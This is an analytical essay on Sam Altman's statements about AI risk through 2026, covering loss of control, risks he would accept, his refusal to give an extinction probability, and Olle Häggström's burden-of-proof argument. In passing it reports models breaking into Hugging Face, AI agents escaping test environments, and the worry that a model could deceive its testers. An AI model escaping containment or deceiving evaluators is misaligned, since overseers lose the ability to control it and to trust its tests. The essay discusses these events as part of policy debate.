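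Altman had raised that second danger before, in his 2015 email about Google and again in 2023, when he worried about autocratic regimes. In August 2026 he returned to it in a podcast with David Senra, saying that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* described him as worried that powerful companies were coming to dominate AI's development. That same week Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, launched a blog for a new OpenAI team founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest long-run AI risk. Ball, who was writing only for himself, gave a reason that Altman's short post lacks, which is that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate with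 them, and automation could remove that need.

Altman kept to the two dangers through the autumn. On 29 October he argued against a single superintelligence in an interview with John Collison of the payments company Stripe (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). They also discussed how to confine a superhuman model to a sealed test environment, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A few days later, on Raj Shamani's podcast, Altman described people who "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to far more capable systems, "and we can't get it back" (quoted in TechRadar, *'We can't get it back'*).

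His worry that people might "intentionally" hand over control was newer. On 18 November, back at the DealBook Summit, he said that people in Silicon Valley were increasingly considering, or even advocating, handing control to AI. He and Brockman agreed that this would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), but differed over the risks and how to prevent it.

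### Risks to accept and risks to refuse

Between the September post and these interviews, Altman distinguished between AI risks he would accept and those he would not, a distinction that many headlines blurred. In a Politico interview published on 4 October, he said that the world should accept "some bad things" in exchange for AI's benefits. Below the headline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, reported that Altman did not think anyone should accept "catastrophic risks". He also ruled out accepting loss of control, according to Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reported that the risks he would accept were misuse, scams and hacks.

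The principle behind this is sound. When a harm is limited, people can weigh it against the benefits, compensate the victims and do better next time, as societies do with cars and medicines. There is no next time after extinction, so the approach Altman has defended since 2023, releasing AI systems and fixing problems as they appear, cannot apply to it.

But the line is hard to draw in practice, because the same model can create both kinds of risk. Altman lists misuse among the acceptable harms, yet the first scenario he gave at the Federal Reserve was misuse of the worst kind. A model that helps a criminal write convincing emails may also help somebody design a virus, and a developer has to decide whether to release it before knowing everything it can do. The same is true of hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, but it was alarming because the models did it, and a stronger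 model that escaped its operators' control might do more damage.

Altman's distinction was also aimed at a rival, Anthropic. Revell described him as pushing back against its call for slower development, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on regulation. Three weeks earlier, Altman had been hinting at a joint slowdown. He could consistently want to slow down for catastrophic risks but not for scams, though the two positions would appeal to quite different audiences.

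### Why did he change?

Altman says he follows the evidence. He says he was hopeful because AI had gone better than people expected, and that the Hugging Face incident was then a wake-up call. He also says that safety, not commercial pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

The evidence did change. EconoTimes also reported that by November, after at least 80 incidents, California's attorney general wanted a court to make OpenAI stop its agents from escaping test environments. OpenAI had moved engineers to safety work before the September alarm, when few outsiders were demanding it. But the timing of Altman's statements doesn't fit this account well. He already knew about the break-in on 2 September, when he said that everything had gone quite well. The main public event between that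 remark and his talk of stopping development was Coxon's resignation, from which he learned little new about AI. He may have seen something inside OpenAI that week, but he has not said so.

The political climate explains that timing better, and it also explains the reversal on licensing, which new evidence does not explain well. Between May 2023 and May 2025, models became more capable and nobody solved alignment, but a new administration and Senate majority took over in Washington and regarded regulation as helping China. After the alarm, when politicians wanted to be seen acting, Altman welcomed a federal safety framework, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

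Commercial interest better explains which dangers he chose to speak about than when he spoke about them. OpenAI builds data centers, which is the answer to scarce AI, and sells AI to everyone, which is at least part of the answer to concentrated power. Loss of control is the exception, because preventing it may require OpenAI to hold back its own products, and delaying a stock market listing is a real cost. His September statements are therefore harder to dismiss as salesmanship than one would expect from the marketing charge of 2023. But the cost is smaller than it looks if every competitor slows down too.

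Altman's audiences may explain some of the change in his framing, but not all of it. The New Yorker alleged in an April 2026 investigation that he tells people what they want to hear, and these interviews offer some support. In July 2025, within days of the Federal Reserve talk, he agreed with almost all of the comedian Theo Von's anxious doubts about AI, according to Fortune (2025). With the G20 ministers, he didn't want to be "too doomer". However, everyone adjusts their tone to the audience, and he also answers different questions. He gave Bowman a list of nightmares at a banking conference, where the audience was unlikely to want one. The setting was the same for his two DealBook appearances, yet in 2024 he expected researchers to solve the problem, and in 2026 he warned that colleagues in his own industry might give control away.

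Most likely, Altman has believed in the danger throughout, the events of 2026 made it more vivid to him, and politics largely determined how forcefully he spoke about it. Private records could test this. If his messages from August 2026 are as worried as his interviews in September, the alarm only made him willing to say what he already thought, but if they are cheerful, it probably determined what he said. His conduct will also be evidence, especially whether OpenAI ever holds back a finished model while a rival releases an equivalent one. If the company lists its shares in 2027, Altman will have to describe the same risks to investors, who least want to hear that he might stop.

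## Has he ever given a probability, and is he right to refuse?

Altman has never put a percentage on human extinction from AI. He came closest in a June 2023 interview with The Atlantic, a few weeks after he signed the extinction statement, which also gave no probability. In the resulting profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023), he says people should take the danger seriously "whether the chance of existential calamity is 0.5 percent or 50 percent". He said he had no exact number, "but I'm closer to the 0.5 than the 50."

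That rules out less than it seems to. A 20% chance is closer to 0.5% than to 50%, since the midpoint is about 25%. If you compare by ratios, which often makes more sense for small probabilities, the midpoint is 5%. Most listeners would probably take him to mean a few percent at most. He also gave no date, and "existential calamity" covers more than extinction. One of his worries was a misaligned model that makes a pathogen which spreads unnoticed for weeks and kills half its victims. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave billions of people alive.

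On 30 July 2026, a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said the odds were "very low" and refused to give a number or a range. He said anyone willing to give an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. He called the odds "very low" even after the Hugging Face break-in, which had become news about a week earlier.

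Six weeks later, on 11 September, Altman was asked about a 10% chance of extinction and said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. An Anthropic researcher had just predicted a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all of humanity by 2030 (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell*). Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reported that he considered even a risk of that size unacceptable. The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026) quotes him most fully. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six," he said, everyone involved has "a tremendous amount of responsibility" and can't let ego or profit get in the way.

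He was a little more forthcoming in an interview with Vanity Fair on 5 October. *Altman深度访谈* (赵, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports him saying that the chance of AI ending human civilization is not zero, and that this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI.

### Two figures he never gave

Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* has a table of well-known people's estimates. In 2025 it listed Altman at ">50%". The footnote cites a June 2016 CNN story about Elon Musk's plans for a household robot, which quoted Altman as saying that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". This is almost certainly his joke at the Airbnb conference, although CNN placed it at a tech forum the previous fall. The quotation in the footnote leaves out the word "probably" and stops before the punchline about great companies. It contains no percentage, and the ">50%" figure has no other support.

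By 2026 the table in *P(doom)* listed him at ">0%" instead. The entry cites MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), a podcast interview by Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer. ">0%" is hardly an estimate, since it means only that Altman doesn't think doom is impossible. The entry doesn't quote the interview, but that matters little because he had already conceded this much by signing the 2023 statement.

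### Other people's numbers

Several of Altman's peers have been more willing to give probabilities. The ranges below for Musk and Amodei come from Shontell, Hinton's comes from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and the survey result comes from Wikipedia's article.

| Who | Figure | Chance of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | "doom" | no date |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | no date |
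| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "doom" | no date |
| An Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | over 10% | the death of all humans | 2030 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | median 5%, mean 14.4% | extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | within 100 years |

The numbers in the second column can't show that everyone thinks roughly the same thing, because people define p(doom) differently. As Axios points out, some use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which plenty of people might survive.

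Estimates also differ in whether they assume that AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and doom a 20% chance if it does, could honestly answer 20% or 10%.

The 2026 table lists Hinton's independent impression as over 50% and his view with everything considered as 10–20%. He can hold both, because the first might be where his own reasoning leads and the second what he believes after allowing for informed people who disagree with him. But a journalist who asks for "your p(doom)" will get only one of the two figures.

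The missing dates matter even more. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% over four years, and the yearly risk stays constant. The chance that humanity survives four years is then 0.9, and thirty years contain seven and a half such periods:

P(extinction within 30 years) = 1 − 0.9^(30/4) ≈ 0.55

The same yearly risk, about 2.6%, can appear as "10%" or "55%" depending on how far ahead the speaker is looking. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.2% over four years. On this assumption, the survey's median answer and the Anthropic researcher's prediction differ by a factor of about fifty, though the stated figures differ only by a factor of two. This is before allowing for the survey's broader definition.

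The yearly risk is probably not constant. Much of the danger could fall in the few years when AI first surpasses people, and someone who believes that might give nearly the same probability for the next ten years as for the next hundred. But then the estimate also depends on when those years begin, and people disagree about that too.

### The case for refusing

Nobody has a method for calculating the chance of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody has built the kind of system people fear most, so there are no past cases to count. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Hinton, who gives a number anyway, told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

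The best defense of Altman's refusal comes from one of his critics, Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Häggström thinks the risk from AI is very high, yet he declined to calculate it in a post on his Substack, haggstrom. He thinks a world with superintelligent AI is too unfamiliar for any model to give even a partly reliable answer that people couldn't easily have reached without it. In his view, a calculation would then only decorate an argument with "quasi-precision" and unearned prestige, which would violate his professional ethics.

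Newspapers would also print any number Altman gave without its definition or date, and the history of the ">50%" entry shows how long a bad figure can last. People would hear 0.1% as reassurance from a man with something to sell, and they would reasonably respond to 15% by asking why he hadn't already stopped developing AI.

### The case against

This defense applies to exact numbers, but TMZ also asked for a range. "Very low" is already an estimate, and it is so vague that no later event short of extinction could show it was wrong. A doctor might call a 1% risk of death from an operation very low, and an engineer might say the same of a one-in-a-million risk. The 80 million expected deaths at a 1% chance of extinction fall to 8 million at 0.1% and to 8,000 at one in a million. Altman's phrase could describe any of these risks, though governments would treat them as quite different problems.

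Altman could refuse to calculate a probability and still say something useful about the risk, as Häggström does. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) judges the current risk to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He offers this as a judgment that others may contest, not as the output of a model.

The paper is mainly about what Altman owes everyone else. Häggström wrote it in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. In his opening analogy, a taxi driver reaches a drawbridge that has started to rise and offers to jump it with you and your family in the back, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knew the odds for GPT-5, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and the driver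 at least asked his passengers. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes.

If nobody knows the odds, they might be tiny, so the case for more restraint needs a further argument. Häggström argues that the burden of proof is on the developer, who must convincingly show before release that the risk is small. If Altman can't estimate the risk, he hasn't met this standard. I think the standard is right for anyone who exposes other people to a danger they didn't choose. A drug company would not get permission to sell a pill if it said no one could estimate the pill's death rate.

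Häggström accepts that the tolerable level of risk is above zero, because every time he crosses a street there is some minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he crosses anyway. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called a person's maximum acceptable chance of extinction from AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might help against them. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk. He also declines to rest his case on expected deaths alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to conclusions that decision theorists still argue about.

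His warning about repetition is more practical. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. With an independent 2% risk each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50% at the 35th release. The risks wouldn't really be independent, because a model that turns out to be safe is evidence about the next one, but later models are also more capable. Either way, limiting the risk of each release isn't enough without a limit on the total risk.

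Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would stop almost any large engineering project. He instead wants democratic consent from voters who understand the risk. It is hard to see how voters could give that consent if they are told only that the risk is "very low".

The release of GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe, but this is only slight evidence against Häggström, since a driver who takes a 1% risk of a crash will usually get across the bridge. A more serious objection is that his comparison leaves out what happens if OpenAI waits and a less careful company doesn't. He thinks the belief that someone else will do it anyway explains OpenAI's behavior but doesn't excuse it. That is fair as a moral judgment, but it doesn't show whether a pause by one company would make anyone safer. Answering that requires comparing the risk of OpenAI going ahead with the risk of a less careful company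 doing so, which is difficult when Altman, who knows most about the first risk, won't give even a range.

A published range would still be partly a guess, and Altman has an obvious interest in making it low. But he could state an upper limit on the probability of a specific event by a specific date, such as the death of all humans by 2035, and say what evidence would make him raise it. Outsiders could then challenge his reasons and compare his answer with the one he gives a year later.

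### Do his answers fit together?

Altman has said that the risk is very low, that he doesn't know how anyone could estimate it at 10%, and that a 10% risk is unacceptable. The first and last claims are consistent, since a person can think a bridge is safe and also think nobody should drive over a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing.

The middle claim is ambiguous. Altman may have meant only that nobody can tell 10% from 6%, in which case he can still believe that the true figure is far below both. But if he meant that nobody can say anything about the odds, he had no basis for calling them "very low". The charitable reading is that he has a rough upper limit in mind and objects only to precision, but then he could have given TMZ a range. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" also seems inconsistent with "very low", since few people would call a 6% chance of everyone dying very low. He was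 probably borrowing the interviewer's figure for the sake of argument, not revising his own.

Altman has twice said that the exact probability doesn't matter. In 2023 he said this of 0.5% and 50%, and in 2026 of 10%, 8% and 6%. He is right if the question is whether to take the danger seriously, because any of those numbers would justify an enormous effort. But the number does matter in deciding whether to release the next model, since Aaronson would go ahead at 0.5% and almost nobody would at 50%.

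Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is OK. Taken literally, that rules out any risk above zero, but three weeks later he said the risk was above zero. He can't have meant it literally, since he is still building. The remark makes more sense if he has a limit in mind that he hasn't stated. He calls even 6% intolerable, so he presumably believes the risk from OpenAI's work is lower than that. His 2026 answers offer nothing closer to a number, and he has never stated this one himself.

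According to Fortune, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. Häggström doubts that current tests could support such a case, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a clever enough model could deceive its testers. Still, a safety case has to show that a model is safe enough, so somebody at OpenAI must have a view about how much risk is too much.

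The other hint is in the Vanity Fair interview. 赵 reports that Altman compared AI with aviation, where planes crash even under very strict regulation, and that he thought the political process should decide how much risk is acceptable, not technology companies alone. Aviation regulators express acceptable risk as a number, generally a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would destroy an airliner. They can do this because engineers have decades of data on parts and crashes. Nobody has such data for superintelligence, but if politicians are to set the limit for AI, they need an estimate to compare with it, and the companies have most of the evidence. In the same interview Altman said that OpenAI had held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it did not meet the company's safety standard, but he didn't say what chance of disaster that standard allows.
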